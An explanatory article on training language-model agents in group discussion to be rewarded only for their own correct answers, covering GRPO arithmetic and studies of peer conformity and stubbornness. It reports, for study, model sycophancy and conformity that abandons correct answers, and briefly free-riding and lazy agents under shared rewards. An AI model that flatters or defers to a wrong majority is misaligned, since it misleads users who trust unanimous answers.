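# Rewarding language-model agents for their own correct answers in group reasoning

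## What does it mean to reward each agent for its own final answer?

In multi-agent discussion, several copies of a language model, or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. Many papers call this multi-agent debate, although nobody assigns the agents opposing sides. Developers can train models for this setting with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts towards the kind of output that scored well. An *individual-correctness reward* scores each agent only on whether its own final answer is right, whatever the rest of the group concludes. Most of the evidence from training with this reward comes from open models that are small by current standards (about 3 to 14 billion parameters) and from questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

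### One discussion and four ways to score it

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out a protocol that later work still uses. Each agent first answers alone, then receives a prompt that contains the responses of its peers (the other agents) and asks for an updated answer. The second step can repeat. One round in which every agent answers is a *turn*. The experiments mostly used three agents and two rounds, with all agents running on a ChatGPT model of the time. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among agents that never saw each other's answers was right 69.0% of the time, and discussion reached 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the corresponding figures were 77%, 81% and 85%.

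One of their examples is the question of how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Here is a made-up discussion of that question.

In the first turn, Agent A does the sum correctly and answers 595. Agents B and C read the last clause backwards, give the chest half as many emeralds as rubies, and answer 385. In the second turn, Agent A sees that both peers answered 385, writes that it must have misread the question, and changes its answer to 385. Agent B sees that one peer agrees with it and keeps its answer. Agent C goes through Agent A's working, finds its own mistake with the emeralds, and changes its answer to 595. The discussion ends with two agents at 385 and one at 595, so a majority vote returns 385, which is wrong.

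Agent A has made a *harmful revision*, a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. Agent C has made a *useful revision*, a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. One agent in three was right before the discussion and one in three is right after it, so the group's average accuracy stays the same despite both revisions.

The table shows what each agent would earn under four possible rewards. The last column shows what Agent A would have earned if it had stuck to 595 and the other two had behaved as before.

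| Reward | Agent A (595, then 385) | Agent B (385, then 385) | Agent C (385, then 595) | Agent A, had it kept 595 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average correctness of the group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correctness of the majority answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with the majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Agent A gives up the right answer, it loses a full point under own correctness. Under the group average, it loses a third of a point, because its score is averaged with those of two other agents. Under agreement with the majority, Agent A loses nothing, and only Agent C, which got the question right, loses points.

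In the majority-correctness row, Agent A's full point depends on Agent C. If Agent C had stayed at 385, the majority answer would have been wrong whatever Agent A did, and Agent A would have earned nothing by holding out. Agent B gets a full point for a wrong answer if Agent A keeps 595, because the majority is then right. Under own correctness, an agent's score depends only on its own last answer and the answer key, so nothing its peers write at the end can change it.

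The group average and the correctness of the majority answer are both *shared rewards*, scores that depend on several agents' answers and go to all of them. Agreement with the majority is the only one of the four rewards that needs no answer key. This makes it easier to use, but it rewards correct answers only when the majority is correct.

Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists free-riding among the main risks of shared outcome rewards. For individual rewards, it lists lazy agents and overfitting to the subtasks an agent can already solve. Individual rewards are also less common in the survey. Of the 84 works in its pool, Zhang tags 4 as using an individual reward, 10 as using a shared one and 15 as mixing several kinds. Zhang picked the pool by hand and many of the works involve no training, so these counts don't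 show how common each kind of reward is across the field.

### From a checked answer to a training update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, uses a program to score answers as right or wrong. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and scores the language model's outputs. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function. A response earns a fixed reward if its answer matches the known one and zero otherwise, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences or on how agreeable the response sounds.

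Checkers reject some correct answers, often because of their format, and accept some wrong ones (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*). *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for mathematical reasoning, addresses the formatting errors by rewriting its questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer might be a fraction containing a square root, for example, the rewritten question asks for the sum of the integers in that fraction. This is one reason so much of the evidence concerns competition-style mathematics.

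The usual method for turning scores into changes to the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that most current systems with verifiable rewards use it. GRPO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The "group" in its name is this set of responses, all sampled from one model, not the group of agents in a discussion.

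The training program samples G responses to a prompt and scores each one, giving rewards r₁ to r_G. It then computes for each response an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Subtracting the mean turns "right or wrong" into "better or worse than this model usually does on this prompt". Dividing by the standard deviation puts scores from easy and hard prompts on a common scale. The update then makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Some later systems, including *DAPO*, drop the KL penalty.

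At the start of the second turn, Agent A's prompt contains the question and two peer responses that both end in 385. If the program samples eight responses to this prompt, and two keep 595 while six switch to 385, an individual-correctness reward gives each of the two a score of 1 and each of the six a score of 0.

- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, so subtraction leaves +0.75 for the two correct responses and −0.25 for the six wrong ones.
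- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Division gives advantages of about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one.

The advantages always sum to zero. Each of the two correct responses has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as that of each wrong one, and the advantage of a correct response grows as success becomes rarer. One correct response in eight would have an advantage of about +2.65, while with half of the eight correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Implementations vary slightly; *ThinkPrior* (2026), for example, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the original example. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* does, does not change the advantages.

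If the same eight responses are instead scored for agreement with the majority, and both peers stay at 385, the six responses that switched earn 1 and the two that held out earn 0. The advantages are then +0.58 for switching and −1.73 for holding out. This reward therefore trains Agent A to drop a correct answer that a reward for its own correctness would train it to keep.

GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in that case, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). So if Agent A gives in to its peers in all eight samples, a reward for correctness cannot teach it to hold out, because it never produced a response that held out. It also learns nothing from the prompt if it never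 gives in.

The chance that a group's responses are all correct or all wrong depends on the success rate. If each response is correct with probability p, that chance is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ for a group of G responses. With eight responses, it is about 10% for p = 0.25 and about 92% for p = 0.01. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case from GRPO experiments with a model of about one billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. With a poorly suited prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, and 99.4% of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. With a prompt that raised the rate to 18.3%, about 80% of groups would have had a mix of correct and wrong responses to learn from.

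*DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more questions until the batch contains only mixed ones. In its developers' step-by-step account of a 32-billion-parameter model, adding this filter to the other improvements raised the score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, when rewards are 1 or 0, the size of an ordinary GRPO step on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The step is therefore largest when the responses split evenly, even with the division. Omitting the division multiplies the step by the standard deviation again, which further reduces the weight of lopsided groups. Other things equal, with the division, a group with two correct responses in eight has about 87% of the weight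 of an evenly split group. Without the division, it has 75%.

A reward used in practice can look very much like the worked example. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play every part. The model answers a question eight times alone, and each answer earns +1 or −1. The program puts two of those responses into a new prompt and samples four or eight second-turn responses, each of which earns +1 or −1 for its own final answer. It computes advantages separately for the two turns, so a second-turn response is compared only with others generated from the same pair. The reward has no term for agreement, persuasion or the group's verdict. The method rewards first answers as well as final ones, and how to divide the credit between turns is a separate problem.

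When the reward in GRPO comes only at the end, all tokens of a response share the same advantage. Suppose that in one of its two correct responses, Agent A rechecks the number of emeralds and finds its peers' mistake, while in the other it merely insists that its first answer was right. Both responses get an advantage of +1.73, because the reward depends only on the final number and not on how the agent came to keep it.

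### Why anyone would want this reward

Agents are rewarded for their own final answers because, in a discussion, they abandon correct answers when their peers hold a wrong one. Du and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in 2023, describing their agents as relatively "agreeable". They found that prompts which made the agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer discussions and better final answers. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes the worst outcome, in which social reinforcement leads the whole group to agree on a wrong answer. A user who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability will then trust that wrong answer.

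*Conformity* is the fault of adopting the peers' answer because they hold it rather than because their reasons are good. Not every changed answer is conformity, as the title of *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) indicates. An agent may also change its answer after rereading the question or because a peer's argument is sound. Distinguishing these cases takes some work, as does measuring the rates of harmful and useful revision.

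Researchers usually suspect that preference training makes agents defer to their peers. People who compare two responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher and the language model learns to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. On this account, a model that defers to its users will also defer to its peers. Du and colleagues suggested instruction tuning or RLHF as a possible reason their agents were agreeable, and later papers repeated the explanation with more confidence.

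Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested whether RLHF causes conformity by comparing base models with their instruct versions. A *base* model has only learned to predict the next token of text, and an *instruct* model is the same model after further training on example responses and then RLHF. If RLHF causes conformity, base models should conform much less than instruct models.

The experimenters simulate a group discussion in which every other participant is wrong. They give the subject model a multiple-choice question from the humanities part of MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The prompt also contains short arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer, which the experimenters chose in advance, and it ends by stating that all three models agree. The experimenters kept only questions on which the subject, asked alone, put more than 80% probability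 on the correct letter, so ignorance cannot explain a wrong answer. The subject's *yield* is the share of these questions on which it switches to the other models' answer.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the yield was 75.75%. Much of that came from the claim of unanimity. When the experimenters removed the peers' names and the closing line but kept the arguments, yield fell to 35.75%. When they put back only a line stating that all three perspectives agree, it rose to 81%. Dissent lowered yield. With four peers, yield was 80.25% when all four argued for the wrong answer and 12.75% when one of them argued for the right one. With three peers, even a dissenter that stated the correct letter without giving a reason had most of the effect of one that argued for it. The subject was conforming, because it responded largely to who held which answer.

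The comparison that bears on RLHF covered four model families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) under three kinds of pressure, for twelve combinations. In each, the experimenters used only questions that both the base and instruct versions could answer correctly. The base version yielded at least as often as the instruct version in ten of the twelve. The clearest case is Qwen, whose later training made it less likely to yield when the peers' arguments were placed in the part of the prompt that normally holds the model's own earlier replies. In that format, the base version yielded on 92.0% of questions and the instruct version on 37.9%.

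That is good evidence that RLHF is not the sole origin of conformity, but weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless. In the Mistral family, under pressure from three named peers, the base model yielded on 58.2% of questions and the instruct model on 87.2%. The two versions did not face identical questions for these figures, but the gap is large and in the direction the usual explanation predicts. The comparison also does not separate the two stages of later training, so a helpful effect of training on example responses could mask a harmful effect of RLHF. Kumarappan and Mujoo themselves cite a formal argument by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that RLHF amplifies a tendency already present in the base model, so conformity could originate before RLHF and still be amplified by it.

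The measurements also have limits. The models tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt forces an answer letter as the next token, so the model has no room to work through the question, which is most of what agents do in a real discussion. The experimenters measured yield from the model's internal activations at one layer rather than from written answers. They counted the model as yielding when its state under pressure was closer to the typical state for the wrong letter than to the typical state for the correct one. When they took the measurement at a point without the forced answer and recalibrated, yield under four unanimous peers dropped from 80.25% to 68%. Agents that can write out their reasoning might yield less often than either figure suggests, or they might reason their way to the majority's answer.

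If conformity is partly present before preference training begins, leaving out RLHF or improving its data will not remove it. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that designers should build dissent into the system around the models. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), a separate controller learns to select which peers' answers each model should read. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the discussing models stay unchanged. Rewarding each model for its own correct answer, by contrast, trains the models themselves. Nothing in *Not Just RLHF* is evidence against that approach, since later training may still reduce a tendency that starts in pretraining, and the Qwen result suggests that it sometimes does.

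Such a reward could be expected to affect an agent in one of two ways. One possibility is that it removes the motive to conform, because an agent gains nothing just by agreeing with the majority and loses a point when it joins a majority that is wrong. The agent still gains a point by accepting a valid correction, so it has good reason to read its peers' answers closely and follow them when they are right. On this reading, agents should conform less but still make useful revisions.

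The other reading is that the agent learns to disregard its peers. GRPO reinforces a correct final answer equally strongly whether the agent carefully checked its peers' arguments or just kept its first answer, which is easier. If the agent's first answer is usually correct on the training questions, keeping it earns most of the reward. The agent then stops making harmful revisions because it stops revising at all, and conformity is replaced by *stubbornness*, which means keeping an answer despite a valid correction.

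A trained Agent A would keep its answer of 595 under either interpretation, so a drop in harmful revisions doesn't show which is correct. To distinguish them, we need to know whether Agent C, after the same training, would still read Agent A's working and give up its own answer of 385.

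## How can less conformity be told apart from more stubbornness?

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) names two useful rates. *Resistance* is the share of an agent's initially correct answers that are still correct after it reads its peers' responses, and *utility* is the share of its initially wrong answers that become correct. An agent that conforms less should have higher resistance, and one that has become stubborn should have lower utility. Measuring both rates before and after training is therefore a start, but they also depend on which questions the agent first got wrong, what its peers answered, and how often it changes an answer when simply asked again.

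### Equal accuracy from opposite behaviour

Let *a* be the share of questions an agent answers correctly alone, R its resistance and U its utility. Then

$$\text{accuracy change} = (1-a)\,U - a\,(1-R)$$

The first term counts useful revisions and the second counts harmful ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent equation for models that review their own answers without peers. The equation holds because every answer that is correct at the end either was correct at the start and stayed correct, or was wrong at the start and was corrected.

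Suppose an untrained model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on its own but fewer after reading its peers' responses. Two developers train it in different ways, and neither changes its solo accuracy.

| Model | Resistance | Utility | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 20% | 18 | 8 | 50 |
| Refuser | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
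| Chooser | 80% | 30% | 12 | 12 | 60 |

Both trained models finished ten points above the untrained one. The refuser did so by ignoring its peers, which made the discussion unnecessary. The chooser became better at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections.

The chooser and the refuser would score differently on other questions. If the rates stayed the same on a harder set of 100 questions, where solo accuracy was 40%, the chooser would lose 8 correct answers, fix 18 wrong ones and finish at 50%, while the refuser would stay at 40%. On an easier set with solo accuracy of 80%, the chooser would finish at 70% and the refuser at 80%. Discussion raises accuracy only when U/(1 − R) is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is solo accuracy. At a solo accuracy of 80%, utility must be more than four times the rate of harmful revision.

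Real models can also make similar gains in accuracy while differing in how often they keep correct answers and fix wrong ones. When Yang and colleagues asked models MMLU questions a second time, GLM4-9B's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 65.3% to 66.3%. GLM4-9B kept 83.3% of its correct answers and fixed 32.1% of its wrong ones, while DeepSeek-67B kept 94.8% and fixed 12.9%. In newer models, too, a small gain can result from many corrections offset by new errors. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulation undermines a research recommendation. When GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed its own choices, it made 17 corrections and 15 new errors, for a gain of one point.

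Yang and colleagues also propose a single score that adjusts for solo accuracy. But it uses only the accuracies before and after revision, so the refuser and the chooser would get the same score.

Further turns can widen the differences. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the equation to repeated rounds of self-review. If R and U stay constant and some answers keep changing, accuracy moves towards U/(1 − R + U), whatever its starting value. For the untrained model in the table, that limit is 40%, so more turns would lower its accuracy further, while the chooser would stay at 60%. The formula is only a rough guide for discussions, because the peers' answers also change from turn to turn.

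Resistance alone can't distinguish the refuser from the chooser either, because both improved on it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how much this matters for methods that change only the prompt. They tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly, and peers who unanimously gave the correct answer to questions it had answered wrongly. They define "receptivity" as utility in the second case.

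Five of Hussain and Nielbo's methods required an immediate answer. On each of three question sets, the average results for these methods and the plain prompt fell close to one downward-sloping line, so more resistance went with less receptivity. On MMLU, a prompt telling the model to reflect raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo argue that an instruction can change how much weight a model puts on its own answer, but gives it no new information about which answer is right.

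The sixth method let the model reason through the question first. On the MMLU subjects where these models can work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, it traded one for the other, as the other methods did. A training method therefore has to improve on this trade-off before anyone can credit it with more than a change of instructions could achieve.

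### Why a model that has only learned more can look stubborn

Suppose training raises solo accuracy from 50 to 80 questions in 100. Before training, the model corrected 20 of its 50 wrong answers after reading peers' correct answers, a utility of 40%. After training, it corrects 4 of its 20 wrong answers, a utility of 20%. The model seems to have become half as open to correction.

But the original 50 may have been a mixture. Say 30 were moderately hard, and the model repaired 16 of them, while 20 were very hard, and it repaired 4. After training, the model solves the 30 moderately hard questions alone and still repairs 4 of the 20 very hard ones. Utility halved because the questions that were easier to repair are no longer among the wrong answers.

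An early experiment in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) shows that a model's correction rate can depend heavily on whose errors it is given. GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of the faulty mathematics solutions written by LLaMA-2-70B, 26.9% of those written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 8.0% of its own. Because GPT-4 was the corrector each time, a difference in general correction skill can't explain the gap. The paper suggests that GPT-4's own mistakes were on harder questions.

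Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a similar pattern when three models checked their own work on grade-school problems. A DeepSeek model (94% accuracy) corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5-Turbo (66%) and Claude 3 Haiku (70%) corrected 27% and 29%. Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem rather than getting the arithmetic wrong. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors, its confidence interval overlaps those of the other two, and the models classified their own errors.

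Resistance also depends on how many of a model's correct multiple-choice answers are lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up roughly 12% of correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on the hard science set. They also found that, on MMLU, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of the correct answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer and 73.4% of those it had given up. A model that replaces guesses with knowledge will therefore tend to gain resistance even if it treats its peers as before.

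Better knowledge alone can raise resistance and lower utility, just as stubbornness would. Across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, resistance rises with solo accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.67) and receptivity falls (−0.42). They take this as evidence that whatever helps a model hold a correct answer also makes it slower to accept one. Selection could produce at least part of this pattern.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) ranked nine tasks by difficulty and found that twelve models tended to conform more on the harder ones. This is another reason to match the difficulty of the questions used before and after training. If the later test is easier, conformity may fall even if the training had no effect.

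The peers can change as well. Developers often train one model and then run several copies of it together, so an agent's peers improve when it does and are probably also wrong on the questions it still gets wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured this overlap among five GPT-4o agents. In 49.2% of the cases where an agent reconsidered alone and kept a wrong answer, no peer had the correct answer, so the agent could not have adopted it from the group. A majority of the peers were correct in only 11.3% of those cases.

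In a fair comparison, the model gets the same prompts before and after training, including the question, the first answer and the peer messages. In the example above, if the test used only the 20 very hard questions, both versions would repair 4 of the 20 answers, and the apparent loss of openness would disappear.

If the prompt assigns the trained model a wrong first answer to a question it can now solve, the model may correct it without any help from its peers. The experimenter therefore needs a second set of prompts, identical except that the peer messages are missing, and should compare the model's answer changes with and without those messages. The model may also be less inclined to keep an assigned answer than one it actually gave.

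The alternative is to keep only questions where both versions gave the same first answer unprompted. Kumarappan and Mujoo did something similar when they compared base and instruct models only on questions that both could answer. The results then apply only to questions where training did not change the first answer.

### Are untrained models easier to mislead than to correct?

To judge what training has changed, we also need to know how commonly used open models behave without it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven sets covering logic, science and general knowledge. Each model answered alone, read short messages from six simulated peers, and answered again. The messages named an option but gave no reasons.

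In the baseline condition, three of the six peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers in this condition and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers in the baseline condition and 51.5% when all six peers were correct. Harmful revision therefore rose by 47.3 percentage points and useful revision by 18.8.

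Qu and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap besides models being more easily misled. A bare label may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not enough to help it solve a question it couldn't do. The questions a model first gets wrong are also probably harder than those it first gets right, so the selection problem applies here too.

The choice of baseline probably adds to the gap too. With mixed peers, the correct answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so switching to six wrong peers is a bigger change than switching to six correct ones. Comparing only the unanimous conditions gives a much smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%.

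The averages also combine models that behave very differently:

| Model | Correct answers lost to six wrong peers | Wrong answers repaired by six correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen follows a unanimous group almost regardless of whether the group is right, while Gemma rarely changes its answer in either case. A study that reported only harmful revision would rank Gemma first by a wide margin, even though Gemma accepted only one correction in twenty when all six peers were correct.

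*Not All Flips Are Conformity* found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o. Its authors compared agents with the same number of peers on their side, counting only wrong agents that had at least one correct peer. They also excluded agents that changed their answers when reconsidering alone. After seeing their peers' answers but not their reasoning, initially wrong agents adopted the correct answer 33.1% of the time, and initially correct agents adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time.

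The two findings conflict less than they seem to. When no peer shared its first answer, as in Qu and colleagues' unanimous conditions, GPT-4o was also easier to mislead than to correct (68.4% against 60.1%). When three of the four peers shared it, useful adoption was three times as common as harmful adoption (18.9% against 6.3%). Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct therefore depends partly on how many peers share their answer, and a test that uses only unanimous opposition can't show this.

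### What models change without any peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and followed up on 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer. It reconsidered alone in the first condition, saw its peers' answers in the second, and saw their answers and reasoning in the third.

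An agent changed its answer in 37.0% of the pairs when it had no information about its peers, and in 46.9% when it could see their answers. The changes in the second condition cannot all be attributed to the peers, because more than half were in pairs where the agent also changed its answer in the first. Among the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer without peer information, it switched to a peer's answer in 29.3% after seeing only the peers' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 were useful, 295 were harmful, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

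Reconsidering alone accounted for much of the improvement as well. On the disagreement questions, the agents' average accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' answers and reasoning. So 5.3 of the 9 points gained required no discussion. Across all 4,900 questions, the agents' majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether they had reconsidered alone or read their peers' responses.

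This background rate of change has to be measured on the model being tested, because it varies widely between models. On the same benchmark, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on the prompt's wording. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Training that makes a model more consistent could therefore reduce harmful revision in a discussion without changing how the model responds to peers.

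Even a change that appears only when peer answers are present may have little to do with the peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the speakers from a peer-pressure prompt and kept the answers. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the seven question sets that Qu and colleagues had used. After a model answered, they inserted a block of text and asked the question again. In the main conditions, the block named whichever wrong option the model considered most likely.

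| Text before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Repeated claims for an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders to review the question | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", six times, from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named people who say they think it is X | 66.8% |
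| "The answer is X", six times, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurred even when the lines were not attributed to a speaker. Attributing them to numbered persons lowered harmful revision on average, while attributing them to experts raised it by 12.9 points. When unattributed lines named the correct option, models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 7.6% when asked to double-check. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence and give it more or less weight depending on its label.

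The result seems to conflict with Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, in which removing the peers' names and the claim of unanimity more than halved how much Llama-3.1-8B yielded. But Kumarappan and Mujoo left three arguments in the prompt, while Hu and Qu left six identical assertions, which may convey agreement even when they aren't attributed to anyone. And for Llama, unlike the average model, adding numbered persons raised harmful revision, from 68.6% to 77.8%. Both experiments recorded the model's choice without letting it reason first.

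Comparing results with the no-speaker control helps show what the model learned in training. If harmful revision falls by the same amount with and without speakers, the model has learned to distrust unsupported claims in its prompt. If it falls mainly when there are speakers, the model has become less deferential to peers. Either change could be useful, but only the second reduces conformity as defined here.

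### What a training study should report

A study that claims to reduce conformity should give these figures for the model before and after training, on the same questions:

- **Solo accuracy**, with the number of answers that were right and wrong at the start.
- **Resistance to wrong peers and utility with correct peers**, using the same first answers and the same peer messages for both versions. The tests should include peers who disagree among themselves as well as unanimous groups.
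- **The same two rates without peers**, with the request to answer again worded identically.
- **The same two rates with the peers' answers but no speakers.**
- **The availability of corrections** in live discussion, meaning the share of initially wrong answers for which at least one peer was correct.

Hu and Qu recommend reporting the changes after a plain repeat of the question, after text without speakers and after text with speakers, along with the difference between the last two.

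If resistance rises in the matched test while utility holds steady or rises, and the runs without peers don't show the same change, training has made the agent more selective about its peers. If resistance rises and utility falls, the agent has become more stubborn, even if its accuracy after discussion has improved. If utility falls in live discussion but not in the matched test, it is probably because the questions the agent still gets wrong are harder or because its peers no longer have the answers to them.

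## When should an agent that is paid only for being right follow its peers?

An agent with an individual-correctness reward may earn more under a policy that sometimes gives up correct answers. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, and each is independently right 60% of the time. One agent answers and then learns that both peers chose the other option.

The agent is right and both peers are wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%. The reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4%. So when both peers oppose it, the agent is right only 40% of the time (9.6 out of 24) and earns more by switching.

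If the two peers always make the same errors, the second peer's answer adds nothing to the first's. The agent is right and the peers wrong on 24% of questions, and the reverse is true on another 24%, so switching to the peers' answer whenever they disagree with the agent would not change how often the agent is right.

An agent that reads the arguments can do better than either fixed rule. If it recognises the sound argument 75% of the time, it is right in 75% of these standoffs, whoever the peers are. The table shows the results for agents that have independent peers and change their answer only when both peers oppose them.

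| Policy when both peers disagree | Resistance | Utility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Always follow | 84% | 36% | 64.8% |
| Judge the arguments, 75% reliably | 96% | 27% | 68.4% |

With identical peers, keeping and following both give 60%, and judging gives 72%. Judgement is worth more there because standoffs are twice as common.

The better of the two fixed rules loses 16% of the agent's correct answers to harmful revisions and still comes out ahead. The table also shows that the test for stubbornness can mislead. An agent that moves from following to judging gains 12 points of resistance and loses 9 points of utility, which looks like stubbornness even though the agent has started to read the arguments. An agent that followed its peers in a random quarter of standoffs would also have a resistance of 96%, but its utility would be only 9%, compared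 with 27% for the agent that judges.

An agent's judgement is worth using only if it is more accurate than a head count. If four independent peers all oppose the agent, they are right 77% of the time, so an agent whose judgement is right 75% of the time should follow them. Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two independent peers who agree on a different answer from the agent's are right 76% of the time, and the agent is right 17% of the time. On a mathematics problem with a free numerical answer, two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number. But in the treasure-chest example, Agents B and C both answered 385 because they misread the same clause in the same way, and that kind of agreement is much weaker evidence.

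### What the reward teaches

Suppose a training batch contains 100 standoffs and the peers are right in 60 of them. If the model switches equally often in all of them, GRPO pushes it towards switching on 60 prompts and towards keeping its answer on 40, with the same average force on each, so the net push is towards switching. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, training continues in that direction until it always switches, and the reward for being right has trained it to conform. If the peers had been right in only 40 of the 100, the same reward would have trained it to always keep its own answer.

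The reward therefore favours following peers only to the extent that doing so makes the agent more accurate with the peers it meets in training. What the agent learns can fail when those peers change. Suppose an agent has learned to follow two independent peers, and a developer replaces them with two identical copies of a model that is right half the time. The agent's accuracy falls to 50%, when it would score 60% by ignoring them.

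Copies of one model can provide independent evidence or merely repeat one another, depending on how their errors are spread across questions. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, each copy's answer is independent evidence, but if it is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, a second copy adds no information. Real models lie in between. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a baseline Qwen3-8B model trained without discussion was right 77.7% of the time on a set of competition problems, and a vote over 32 of its answers was right 86.8% of the time. The vote would have been right almost every time if the errors were fully independent, and 77.7% of the time if they were identical.

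### Adding up the evidence

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, write this weighing of evidence as a sum. Let x be the question and c the peers' messages. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x,c)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x,c)}=\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}+\log\frac{P(c\mid \text{correct},x)}{P(c\mid \text{wrong},x)}$$

The left side is the agent's log-odds of being correct after it reads the messages. The first term on the right is its log-odds beforehand, and the last term is the evidence the messages carry. This evidence moves the agent towards the correct answer if it is positive and away from it if it is negative, so it can produce a useful or a harmful revision.

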